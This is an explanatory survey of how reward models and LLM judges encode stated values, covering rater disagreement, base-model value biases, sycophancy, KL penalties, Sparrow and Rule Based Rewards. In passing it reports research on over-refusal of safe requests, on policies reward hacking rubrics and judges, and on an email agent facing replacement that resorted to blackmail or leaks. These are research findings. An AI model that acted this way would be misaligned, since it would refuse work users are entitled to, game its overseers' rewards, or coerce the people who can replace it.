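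The judge was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates several outputs for the same input and favours those with above-average rewards. Each output was a complete evaluation, with 15% of its reward based on format and 85% on accuracy. Larger mistakes lowered the reward more, so swapping a response that deserved 5 with one that deserved 2 was penalised more than swapping a 2 with a 1.

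On the 50 unseen principles, the judge put 81.9% of pairs in the right order, compared with 71.3% for Qwen3-8B, the model it started from, and 82.5% for the much larger GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 was also one of the four models whose scores determined the right answers, which probably helped it. Two human annotators checked every ranking, and the test includes only those that both considered valid.

A version of the judge trained and tested without any principles still reached 67.4% accuracy, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Apparently, many responses are better or worse whatever the principle. The gain from 67.4% to 81.9% is therefore a better measure of how much the judge used the principle than the 81.9% alone.

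The wording of the principle also mattered. The researchers tested the judge on pairs in which a short correct answer competed with a long, polished but incorrect one. Asking for "accurate and detailed" responses worked worse than simply asking for good ones. The judge did best with rules for what to do when accuracy and detail conflicted. "Explain refusals but do not lecture" would similarly leave the judge to resolve a conflict between two goals. It would have less to decide if the principle were "Give one sentence of explanation, and treat anything longer as a lecture."

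Yu and colleagues also tested a principle close to the example value. It required the model to refuse harmful requests, answer safe ones, and make its refusals gentle, with alternatives where possible. They trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 prompts, with RewardAnything as the only source of reward. After training, the model refused slightly fewer safe requests and still refused most unsafe ones. More of its refusals were sympathetic and offered alternatives.

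This is fairly direct evidence that a written principle can change how a model refuses without new labels for that principle. But it comes from one principle and one policy, and the policy and the judge started from the same model. A refusal can also be gentle and still lecture, so a kindly worded lecture could satisfy the principle.

### Judging against a whole specification

AI companies usually state their values in long documents, so a judge might receive the document itself. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI measures whether its models follow the Model Spec. The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, receives the Model Spec, a conversation and a short note on what compliance means in that conversation, then gives a score from 1 to 7. OpenAI takes the median of five scores and counts 6 or 7 as compliant.

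In one test, a developer has told the model to write only a single haiku per response, and a user asks for three. According to the note, only a single haiku complies. Guo and Wolfe say that the Model Spec should be enough in theory, but these notes make grading more accurate in practice. Even a strong judge with the full text benefited when people explained how the text applied to the case.

Measured compliance rates ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, which was also the judge and could have favoured its own reading of the text. Grading takes a lot of computation too. In a run logged on the code page *model spec evals*, the judge processed 33.3 million tokens to grade a model that had used only 0.26 million. That would be a heavy load in training, where a judge may have to score millions of responses.

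Guo and Wolfe present this judge as a way to measure models, not as a source of reward. OpenAI calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and says that different behaviours often need different training techniques. Askell and Carlsmith of Anthropic write that the constitution plays a crucial role in training, but that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect it.

Anthropic also measures this, according to *Constitutional Adherence*, a digest of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Its tests cover 15 dimensions, including whether the model treats excessive caution as having downsides. Mythos Preview scored higher than three earlier models on eight dimensions and roughly tied with the best of them on the other seven. But outsiders can't always tell which values a company has tested. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* points out that published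 evaluations may not clearly correspond to the behaviours in a specification.

*SpecEval* (2025) covers a company's specification more systematically by generating test prompts for each statement in it. Its audit of 16 models focused on whether a company's own model, acting as judge, agreed that the company's models followed each statement. A low score could mean that the responses didn't follow the statement or that the judge misread it.

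In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) used a specification as a source of reward. A 27-billion-parameter model graded its own responses against a text adapted partly from Claude's constitution. It marked each of the text's eight sections as satisfied or not, and the specification score was the share satisfied. The model also wrote separate criteria for each training prompt and checked its responses against them.

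Training on the specification score alone raised the harm score from 22.6 to 26.7 on a test of whether models use tools to carry out harmful requests. Training on the prompt-specific criteria alone lowered it to 16.1, but didn't help much on a test in which an email agent facing replacement could resort to blackmail or leaks. Training on both lowered the harm score to 14.9 and the rate of misconduct in the email test from 79.1% to 9.0%.

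One possible explanation is that broad verdicts are too easy to pass. In a pilot with simpler prompts, the judge passed every response that the model wrote with the specification in its context. If all the responses to a prompt get the same score, reinforcement learning cannot favor one over another. For example, a refusal with a brief lecture could easily pass all eight sections, while a criterion about lecturing would separate it from a plain refusal.

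### What has to change when the wording changes

Suppose developers replace "do not lecture the user when refusing" with "when refusing, give at most one sentence of explanation". Many refusals that used to pass would now fail. The work needed to update the judge depends on where the old wording appeared.

| Where the value enters | Example | What developers must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | Peng and colleagues' classifier | Relabel the affected responses and retrain the judge |
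| A rule in the input, with labels for that rule | Sparrow's rule model | Edit the rule, then probably collect new labels and retrain |
| Weighted criteria | Gaebler and colleagues' 329 criteria | Rewrite the affected criteria and check or refit their weights |
| A principle supplied at scoring time | RewardAnything | Edit the principle |
| A whole specification | SIGMA | Edit the document and regenerate the criteria that depend on it |

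Editing one of Sparrow's rules would change the judge's input immediately, but the new scores might not be accurate. Training did little to stop violations of the rules on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data for these rules and suspect this contributed, along with web searches that returned convincing support for bad answers.

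If a judge accepts any principle, developers can update it by editing the text instead of collecting new labels, but the policy stays the same until they train it again. OpenAI gives this delay as one reason its released models don't fully match the Model Spec.

### Do written principles make a judge more faithful?

Written principles can make a judge more faithful than preferences alone, although a judge can still fail to apply a principle it is given. Results from Sparrow and RewardAnything support the claim of greater faithfulness, as does an experiment in which Gaebler and colleagues added gender stereotypes to the preference labels for job recommendations. Ordinary reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the policy, while rewards based on the written criteria mostly did not.

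The criteria worked here because they limited what the judge could learn. One of them measured whether a response treated people differently by gender, but not which gender benefited, so no weight on it could favour stereotypes in particular. But a judge restricted to a list of criteria can't directly reward or penalise anything missing from it.

In another test, a written principle failed to control the judgments. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet when Gaebler and colleagues fitted weights to the rankings that Gemma 3 12B had made under its guidance, sycophancy got a positive weight. The weight was close to zero for a second model and negative for a third. Because sycophancy was a separate criterion, the researchers could find and correct the problem. An ordinary reward model trained on the same rankings could have learned the same preference without revealing it.

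Judges may fall back on what people generally like. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tested Qwen3 models of several sizes as judges with explicit criteria. With these criteria, the judges could prefer different responses for different purposes, but they were consistently less accurate when a criterion went against the majority's preference. The review *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites research in which language models often relied on their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in their instructions. If most people like long, caring refusals, a judge might keep rewarding them despite a rule against lecturing.

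Vague values are also harder to apply than strict requirements. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a judge first compared responses on hard rules and used softer principles to break ties. About 41% of pairs tied on the hard rules. In these pairs, the average score on the principles was higher for the benchmark's preferred response only 58–59% of the time, not far above chance. Tied pairs may be harder to judge in general, but the result may still apply to values such as "do not lecture", which are closer to soft principles than to hard rules.

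A judge's written reasons don't necessarily determine its verdict. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained judges to compare two responses by writing their own criteria, deciding which response does better on each one, and then naming an overall winner. When reinforcement learning rewarded the judges only for naming the correct winner, their accuracy on the winner rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but their accuracy on the individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A judge trained this way might mark a response as not lecturing simply because it already favors that response.

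To correct this, the researchers added a second model that assessed one criterion at a time without seeing which response the judge had chosen overall. The judge received extra reward when its verdict on a criterion matched this model's. Together with training on good examples of criteria, this raised accuracy to 76.7% on the winner, but only 65.8% on the individual criteria.

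## Does the judge end up with the values that were stated?

A judge usually ends up with the stated values only in part. It can differ from them before it scores any responses in training. The labels it learns from record what raters chose, which may not match the guidelines. The judge also starts as a language model that favours some words and ideas over others, and training on comparisons may not remove those leanings.

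### What raters put into the labels

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their questions to five raters each. Two of the researchers then answered 100 of these questions for each of two tasks. The table shows how often two people picked the same best response out of four.

| Who answered | Happiest continuation | Best Reddit summary |
|---|---|---|
| Two people choosing at random | 25% | 25% |
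| Two raters | 38% (±2) | 46% (±2) |
| A rater and a researcher | 44% (±5) | 38% (±5) |
| Two researchers | 62% (±5) | 61% (±5) |

The paper's main text describes the 38% and 46% as agreement between researchers and raters, but the breakdown in its appendix lists them as agreement between raters. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two raters scored 0.17 on happiness and two researchers 0.49.

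Ziegler and colleagues blame part of the disagreement on the task. Often every summary had some fault, so a rater had to weigh an inaccuracy against a missing point or clumsy grammar. They suggest asking raters to describe what is wrong with a summary instead. Two raters who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that both faults are real.

Random disagreement among raters doesn't necessarily mislead a judge. If raters split 60–40 on a pair of responses, the comparison loss is lowest when the judge gives the more popular response a 60% chance of winning, so the judge learns a small difference in score. A habit that raters share does more damage because it can't be distinguished from a value in the labels.

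On happiness, raters agreed with the researchers slightly more often than with one another, which would happen if everyone had the same aim and the raters made more random mistakes. On summaries, raters agreed with one another more often than with the researchers, which would happen if the raters shared a shortcut. Both gaps are barely larger than the margins of error.

The shortcut on summaries was probably the preference for copied sentences, which was not part of any instruction. Ziegler and colleagues also offer a more benign explanation for the policy's copying, which is that the original model sometimes copied and training reinforced this because it kept summaries accurate. Their own check supports this, as they found 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries from the copying policy accurate, compared with 6 of 30 on each task from the model before training.

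Raters preferred the first three sentences of the source to a human-written summary 97% of the time on Reddit posts and 89% on news articles. Accuracy alone can't explain this, but it would make sense if raters saved time by checking whether summaries were copied from the source. Ziegler and colleagues admit they failed to detect and penalise this habit, partly because they needed labels so fast.

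Ziegler and colleagues couldn't establish that their judge was "smart beyond rewarding copying". The trained policy opened 28.3% of its Reddit summaries with the post's first three words, but only 0.2% when the post began with a word such as "hi". The untrained model also skipped greetings, so this selectivity isn't clear evidence that the judge recognised important content.

### What the judge inherits from its base model

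A mismatch can also come from the pretrained language model that the judge starts from (its base model), and better labels would not remove it. One way to see a base model's influence is to score every token in the judge's vocabulary as a one-word answer to a question. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) did this for ten public reward models with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of these judges on the same comparisons, one starting from Google's Gemma 2 and the other from Meta's Llama 3. The Gemma judge gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama judge to variants of "Freedom".

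To find out whether this was a pattern, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the same ten judges on word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. Agency words, such as "success" and "capability", concern a person's own goals and abilities. Communion words, such as "friends" and "love", concern relationships. This time the researchers scored only the listed words, but as answers to 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

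When ranking answers to "the best thing", Llama judges placed agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma judges did. The pattern reversed for "the worst thing", so Llama judges do not simply give agency words high scores whatever the question.

The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43. Cohen's d is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. If the ranks follow a bell curve, a value of 0.4 means that a random draw from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The two families therefore overlap heavily, but they differ more at the top of the ranking, which is where training would push a policy. The ten highest-scoring tokens included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma judge, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for a Llama judge.

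A second set of lists covered five moral themes. Llama judges ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma judges did as answers to "the best thing", and ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. Only the difference for care clearly reversed for "the worst thing". The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity had the same direction for both questions, so they may reflect a general preference for the words rather than for what they describe.

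Comparing the ten public judges isn't enough to establish the cause. Three of the four Gemma judges had 27 billion parameters, while none of the six Llama judges had more than 8 billion, and their developers used different data and methods. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same difference in the language models themselves. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 of the listed nouns, and found the same split both before and after the models were trained to follow instructions.

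They also ranked every token that the two families share, using the score

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

where p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. The difference in logarithms shows which model favours the token. Multiplying by the average probability keeps out tokens that neither model would ever write. If Gemma gave "Love" a probability of 0.5 and Llama gave it 0.1, the score would be 0.3 × (−1.61), or −0.48. To check the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the score recovered those words. They then compared Llama models of 1 to 70 billion parameters with Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with the size of the models.

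### Why a small dataset leaves more of the base model in place

Christian and colleagues then trained their own judges on the same data with the same settings, starting from the 3-billion-parameter Llama and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. They saved a copy of each judge after every 1,000 updates and used it to score its whole vocabulary. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two judges was widest at the start, narrowed over about the first 4,000 updates, and then persisted. The Gemma judge raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama judge shifted in the opposite direction, raising its score for "families" and lowering it for "decision".

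In runs on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another source, the amount of data mattered more than its source. The gap between Llama and Gemma judges faded only after roughly 100,000 comparisons. Judges that started from a third family, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma judges did, and they still differed from both other families after the largest run.

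The likely reason is that a judge starts with the base model's weights, and gradual training tends to change them only as much as the labels require. A comparison between two answers about Python code barely constrains how the judge ranks "freedom" and "love", so many ways of scoring responses fit the same labels. A larger dataset has more comparisons that bear on any particular value.

A small dataset also means fewer updates. The researchers went through each dataset twice, 16 comparisons at a time, so 13,000 comparisons gave only about 1,600 updates. In the run on 77,000 comparisons, the gap was still narrowing after about 1,600 updates.

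More data of the same kind may not be enough. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that no number of comparisons fully determines the reward, so questions that the pairs don't cover remain unsettled. The training method can matter too. Christian and colleagues found a striking gap between public Llama and Gemma judges trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had used a method that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

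Many small judges learn from far fewer than 100,000 labels. The 3-billion-parameter judge in *Codifying the Judge*, for example, learned from 20,000 pairs. This evidence suggests that when its developers chose a base model, they also chose values. Christian and colleagues tested only judges that score a response as a whole, so the finding may not apply to a judge that checks one narrow criterion at a time.

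Their evidence also rests mostly on one-word answers, and few real responses are that short. In 2025, Christian and colleagues searched for longer high-scoring answers with an algorithm that swaps tokens one at a time. They found similar patterns, but many of the answers were ungrammatical, and the search used only one judge, a 2-billion-parameter model. The 2026 training runs covered three model families, with Qwen as an exploratory addition, and one pair of values. They measured only the judges, so they don't show how much of a judge's leaning would reach a policy.

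### Length, flattery and other matters of style

Judges also reward ways of writing that no guideline mentions. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) isolated these preferences in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by having a language model rewrite responses to add one feature, such as jargon, and then rewrite them again to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites keeps side effects of rewriting from affecting the result. They tested five features on 100 questions each, and three people judged every pair.

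The study tested four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same public data, and three commercial language models acting as judges. Across all the features, the judges disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of pairs. The reward models did worst on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed with people more than half the time. Their strong preferences were not always faults. They chose responses with lists in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked lists too, so disagreement there was only about 15%.

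The reward models chose flattering responses about as often as people did (about 50% of pairs), while the commercial models chose them in roughly 75–85% of pairs. These models date from 2024 and 2025, but the result is a warning for developers who train a small judge on a large model's labels.

The preferences were visible in the training data, but they were weaker. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one response contained a list, the response with the list won 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, the response with jargon won 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that judges exaggerate small imbalances in their labels. Part of the exaggeration comes from the test, which counts wins and ignores their margins. If two responses differ only in jargon, even a tiny bonus for jargon decides every pair. In training, where responses differ in many ways, the same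 bonus might rarely matter until the policy learns to use jargon to earn it.

Attempts to remove a stylistic preference can produce the opposite preference. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using wrong answers, correct answers of similar length, and correct answers padded to almost three times that length. An older model did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually chose the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had selected the training data to discourage padding, were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded.

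All five judges penalised expressions of doubt. They preferred a plain wrong answer to the same wrong answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front of it, and their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer carried such a phrase. This conflicts with some developers' stated values. For instance, the criteria that Gaebler and colleagues drew from Anthropic's constitution include one against overstating certainty.

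Fein and colleagues also had the user suggest an answer. They kept only questions the judge got right without a suggestion, so that reasonable uncertainty couldn't explain why the judge agreed with a mistaken user.

| Judge | Sided with a user who was wrong | Chose the right answer when the user was right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, from Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork, from Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 89% |
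| Skywork, from Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Allen AI, from Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
| OpenAssistant, from DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

The three Skywork judges share a training recipe, so the base model again seems to explain the differences between them. A test needs both correct and mistaken users, because with correct users alone, the Allen AI judge's near-perfect result would have looked like accuracy.

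Judges also slightly favour responses that resemble the writing of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable a response was under one language model than under a group of others, and correlated this with the judge's score. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, but every judge had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with some models. A policy could therefore gain a little reward by writing like a model the judge favours, regardless of what the response says.

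### Testing a judge before using it

A high score on a public benchmark is weak evidence that a judge holds the stated values, because a judge can score well by learning superficial features that predict the benchmark's labels. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a search for such features in RewardBench 2, a widely used test of reward models. Length and formatting predicted many of the labels. Apologetic refusals predicted the labels almost perfectly in the safety questions, and the presence of headings helped predict them in the factual questions.

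Paired rewrites are a more direct test, and developers can write them for their own values. For "do not lecture the user when refusing", they would take plain refusals, add a lecture to each, and check that the judge lowers the score. They would also need pairs where the added text is useful, such as a pointer to a safer alternative, to check that the judge isn't just penalising length. Human choices on the same pairs show how strong the preference ought to be. The number of pairs also matters, and *reward-lens* (2026), a software library with ready-made tests of this kind, includes only one to three per bias. One judge appeared to penalise confident wording and another to reward it, but the library's documentation describes such results as only a rough indication of direction.

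Scoring a whole vocabulary can reveal problems that nobody thought to write pairs for. Christian and colleagues compared their ten judges' rankings with a ranking of more than 7,000 things, people and concepts by volunteers on a website. The volunteers ranked "Black people" about 200th, and the judges ranked it 6,591st on average. One possible cause is training for harmlessness. If many of the offensive responses in the data mention a group, a judge can learn to give lower scores to any mention of that group. The volunteers weren't a representative sample, and a one-word answer has no context, but a developer whose stated values include equal respect would want to investigate. The same search takes little compute and can also be used to compare judges with different base models.

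A developer can also try to describe the judge's preferences in words. One way is to list criteria and fit weights on them to the finished judge's rankings, as Gaebler and colleagues did with language models. This would reveal any weight with the wrong sign, such as a positive weight on sycophancy, but only for behaviours on the list. *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts without a list, generates explanations for a judge's choices, and keeps those that survive a test with altered responses. It identified six suspected biases from 50 pairs scored by a 7-billion-parameter judge, including biases towards prestigious-sounding language and doubts expressed as numbers.

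A second language model, preferably from a different family, can check the judge's verdicts. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested nine models on factual questions with misleading cues, such as a claim that most people chose a given answer. Every model fell below 91% accuracy on at least one kind of cue, and a checker from the same family recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Which checker from another family worked best depended on the kind of cue.

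All of these tests use responses chosen in advance, and a policy in training will write different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it to another feature, even if the tester knows the true value of every response. They also retested a published correction for length. Over all prompts together, it cut the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But training compares responses to the same prompt, and among those, all four of the newer judges tended to give shorter responses higher scores after the correction. In three of them, the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

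Their alternative needs a policy but no reinforcement learning. The developer samples many responses to each prompt from the model about to be trained, keeps the one the judge scores highest, and compares these winners with ordinary responses. If the winners are longer, more confident or more flattering without being more correct, the judge is rewarding something nobody asked for. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating the test with at least two starting models of different lineages, because the same judge can affect each differently.

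## How are the scores combined into one reward, and what did a sign error do?

In most training runs, the judge's score is only part of the reward. Developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and many add scores from other judges or from simple programs. A mistake in this arithmetic can ruin training even when the judge scores well. In 2019, a bug at OpenAI reversed the sign of the judge's score, and the policy learned to write only sexually explicit text.

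### The score minus the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues trained their policies on the reward

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where r is the judge's score for response y to prompt x, π is the policy and ρ is the reference model. The logarithm, or log-ratio, is zero when the two models are equally likely to write the response, and it grows as the response becomes more likely under the policy. The number β sets the price of that growth. For news summaries the researchers used a β of 0.1. A summary that had become 22,000 times more likely under the policy has a log-ratio of 10, so it lost one point. Since they had rescaled the judge's scores, one point is one standard deviation among the starting model's responses. For Reddit summaries they set β to 0.03, and the same shift cost only 0.3 points.

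Averaged over the policy's own responses, the reward is the average judge score minus β times the KL divergence. The policy that maximises this average has a simple form:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{opt}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\rho(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the optimum, solve the equation for r and put the result into the average reward, which becomes

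$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{opt}})$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when the policy equals π_opt, so no other policy can do better.

The optimal policy is therefore the starting model with its probabilities reweighted by the judge's scores. Suppose the starting model answers a prompt with a dull sentence 90% of the time and a cheerful one 10% of the time, and the judge scores them 0 and 1. The optimal policy writes the cheerful sentence 23% of the time with a β of 1, 45% with a β of 0.5, and more than 99.9% with a β of 0.1. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy comes to write only the highest-scoring text, however unlikely the starting model was to write it.

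The gibberish from the 2019 side experiment shows what that text can look like. Without the penalty, the policy answered three unrelated excerpts from novels with the same string of words, beginning "These These These sound flowed". Ziegler and colleagues tried replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for varied output. This produced more varied gibberish, such as "Love this ride instantly tightly", with the same near-perfect score from the sentiment classifier.

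The penalty also keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the judge was trained on. But it doesn't distinguish changes that improve responses from changes that produce responses the judge scores too highly.

### Adjusting β during training

Ziegler and colleagues found that two runs with the same β but different random starting conditions could end at quite different distances from the reference model. This made the runs hard to compare. For the two style tasks they therefore chose a target divergence and let β change during training:

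$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_t \,\|\, \rho) - \mathrm{target}}{\mathrm{target}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 11, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 15 nats the error would be 0.5, but the formula clips it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%, the most it can in one update. β falls when the policy is below the target. Doubling β takes at least 35 updates, which is quick in a run of nearly 2,000 batches.

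With this rule, developers choose how far the policy may move instead of how heavily to penalize movement. On the artificial sentiment task, policies that moved further earned higher scores but wrote less naturally.

### Adding scores from several judges

A single score can't show whether a response was helpful, harmless or both, so Glaese and colleagues trained Sparrow on several. For the chatbot's own turns in a conversation, the reward was

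$$R = \tilde{r}_{\mathrm{pref}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde{r}_{\mathrm{rule}\,i} - (\text{length penalty}) - (\text{format penalty})$$

The first term of the reward came from models that predicted which response raters would prefer, and the second was the rule model's average score over n rules. A program subtracted a small amount for every token and a large amount for a badly formatted turn. The researchers also penalised divergence from the starting model, with a weight of 0.2.

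The tildes mark scores that the researchers rescaled, using a running average and standard deviation, before adding them. Preference scores have no fixed range, while a rule score is a probability between 0 and 1. Without rescaling, the score with the wider spread would have determined most comparisons.

Training on the preference score alone made raters like the chatbot more, but also made it break more rules. Adding the rule scores lowered the violation rate, and adding hostile questions to the training prompts lowered it further. When people tried to make the finished chatbot break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. Helpfulness and harm avoidance will always conflict to some extent, because a chatbot that refuses to answer any question breaks no harm rules but doesn't help anyone.

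Averaging works poorly when one broken rule should be enough to disqualify a response. Suppose the rule model gives a response a 95% chance of following each of 23 rules, for an average of 0.95. If the chance for one rule drops to 1%, the average only falls to 0.91. When the finished chatbot chose among several drafts, Glaese and colleagues instead multiplied the rule probabilities and took the nth root, where n is the number of rules. This gives one clear violation much more influence, and in the same example the score falls from 0.95 to 0.78.

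### Rule Based Rewards

OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards method adds a score from yes-or-no checks to an ordinary helpfulness score. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes problems with human safety labels that led to the method. For example, some annotators ranking responses about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. Correcting this kind of bias often means collecting the labels again.

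The researchers started from written guidelines on erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, which specify how to respond to each type of request. The model should refuse some requests briefly, decline others while acknowledging the user's state with empathy, and answer the rest, including harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a request to classify a hateful text.

They then broke the guidelines into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a response. One is that the response contains a short apology. Another is that it "contains judgmental language that criticizes the user's request" or the user's values, which comes close to the value "do not lecture the user when refusing". Rules rank the possible combinations of propositions. When the model should refuse, a plain refusal ranks above a judgmental one, which ranks above giving the user the forbidden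 content.

A language model called the grader checks each proposition. It reads the conversation, the proposition and a few worked examples, and the program uses the grader's probabilities for "yes" and "no". The researchers tuned the grader's instructions by hand on 518 responses they had labelled. They used a grader comparable in size to GPT-4, since smaller ones were much less accurate. They also chose a model trained only to be helpful, because it identified disallowed content more precisely.

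Each probability becomes a feature φᵢ of the response. Further features give the probability that the response belongs to each of five broader classes, from ideal to disallowed. Altogether there are 18 to 23 features, depending on which kind of response is right. The total reward for a prompt p and a response c is

$$R_{\mathrm{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\mathrm{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where R_rm is the score from a reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons and the wᵢ are weights.

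To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four responses to each of several thousand prompts. For a request that the model should refuse, these might be a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the forbidden content. The rules determine the right order. The researchers then minimised a hinge loss over pairs in which response a should beat response b:

$$\mathrm{loss}(w) = \mathrm{average\ of}\ \max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\mathrm{tot}}(p,c_b) - R_{\mathrm{tot}}(p,c_a)\big)$$

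The loss for a pair is zero once the better response leads by at least one point. Suppose the reward model gives a plain refusal 0.2 and a judgmental one 0.5, and the grader estimates a 5% chance that the first contains judgmental language and a 90% chance that the second does. With a weight of −1 on the proposition that a response contains judgmental language, the totals are 0.15 and −0.40. The plain refusal leads by 0.55, so the loss is 0.45. With a weight of −2, the totals are 0.10 and −1.30, and the loss is zero.

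Weights fitted to the total reward can correct for the particular reward model's biases. In this example, the reward model scored the judgmental refusal slightly higher, so the weight had to be large enough to reverse that ranking. Fitting takes minutes on a laptop because there are so few weights, and about 300 prompts for each kind of response were enough.

The researchers also tried setting weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for a disallowed one, and then multiplying them by ten. Both versions generally made the policy refuse more safe requests than the fitted weights did. With the larger weights, the policy was about as safe as one trained on human safety labels and refused fewer safe requests.

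Mu and colleagues compared three large policies. Members of the research team judged the responses without knowing which policy had written them.

| Training data | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels added | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule Based Rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

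The F1 score here is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so it falls sharply if either is low. Rule Based Rewards beat human labels by 5.4 points, almost entirely because the policy refused fewer safe requests, though human labels did better on safety alone.

The helpfulness-only policy, which had no safety data, scored 95.8, which is 1.3 points below the policy trained with Rule Based Rewards. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7 or 0.8, so this test barely distinguishes the two, partly because it included only 70 requests that called for a brief refusal. A larger test, with 790 unsafe requests from real users, gives better evidence that the rules made the policy safer. Llama Guard, a separate safety filter, passed 85.7% of responses from the helpfulness-only policy, 95.2% from the one trained with Rule Based Rewards and 98.8% from the one trained on human labels.

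The human labels were also a difficult baseline to build. The first policy trained on them refused every safe request in the evaluation. Annotators had provided too few examples of needless refusals with low scores, so the reward model rated such refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers added refusals from a list of about 50 as bad examples and trained again. The 91.7 figure comes from this repaired version, which may still have had a milder form of the same fault. A direct check avoids this problem because the grader penalises any needless refusal the policy writes, even if the labels contain no example of it.

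Adding Rule Based Rewards to an overly cautious reward model trained on human safety labels also cut refusals of safe requests by about 16 points. Mu and colleagues expect the method to be harder to apply to tasks for which nobody can write clear propositions, such as judging an essay. For those tasks, they suggest leaving overall quality to the reward model and using rules for specific requirements, such as avoiding slang.

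### When high marks make up for a serious failure

Any weighted sum lets a response make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes the usual version, which normalises the sum so that rewards are comparable between prompts with different numbers of criteria. The alternative is to give the judge the whole list of criteria, labelled by importance, and ask for one score. Developers then don't have to choose numerical weights, but they can't see how the judge weighed the criteria against each other.

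In an invented example, a response to a risky request is scored on four criteria. Leaving out dangerous instructions is worth 4 points, while acknowledging the user's situation, not lecturing and offering a safer alternative are worth 2 points each. A response that includes the dangerous instructions but meets the other three criteria gets 6 out of 10. A bare refusal that leaves out the instructions and doesn't lecture also gets 6, so the reward does not favor the safe response. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this compensation as a form of reward hacking, in which the policy collects points from easy criteria while missing a critical one. It considers one possible remedy, grouping criteria so that a response earns credit only if it meets all of them.

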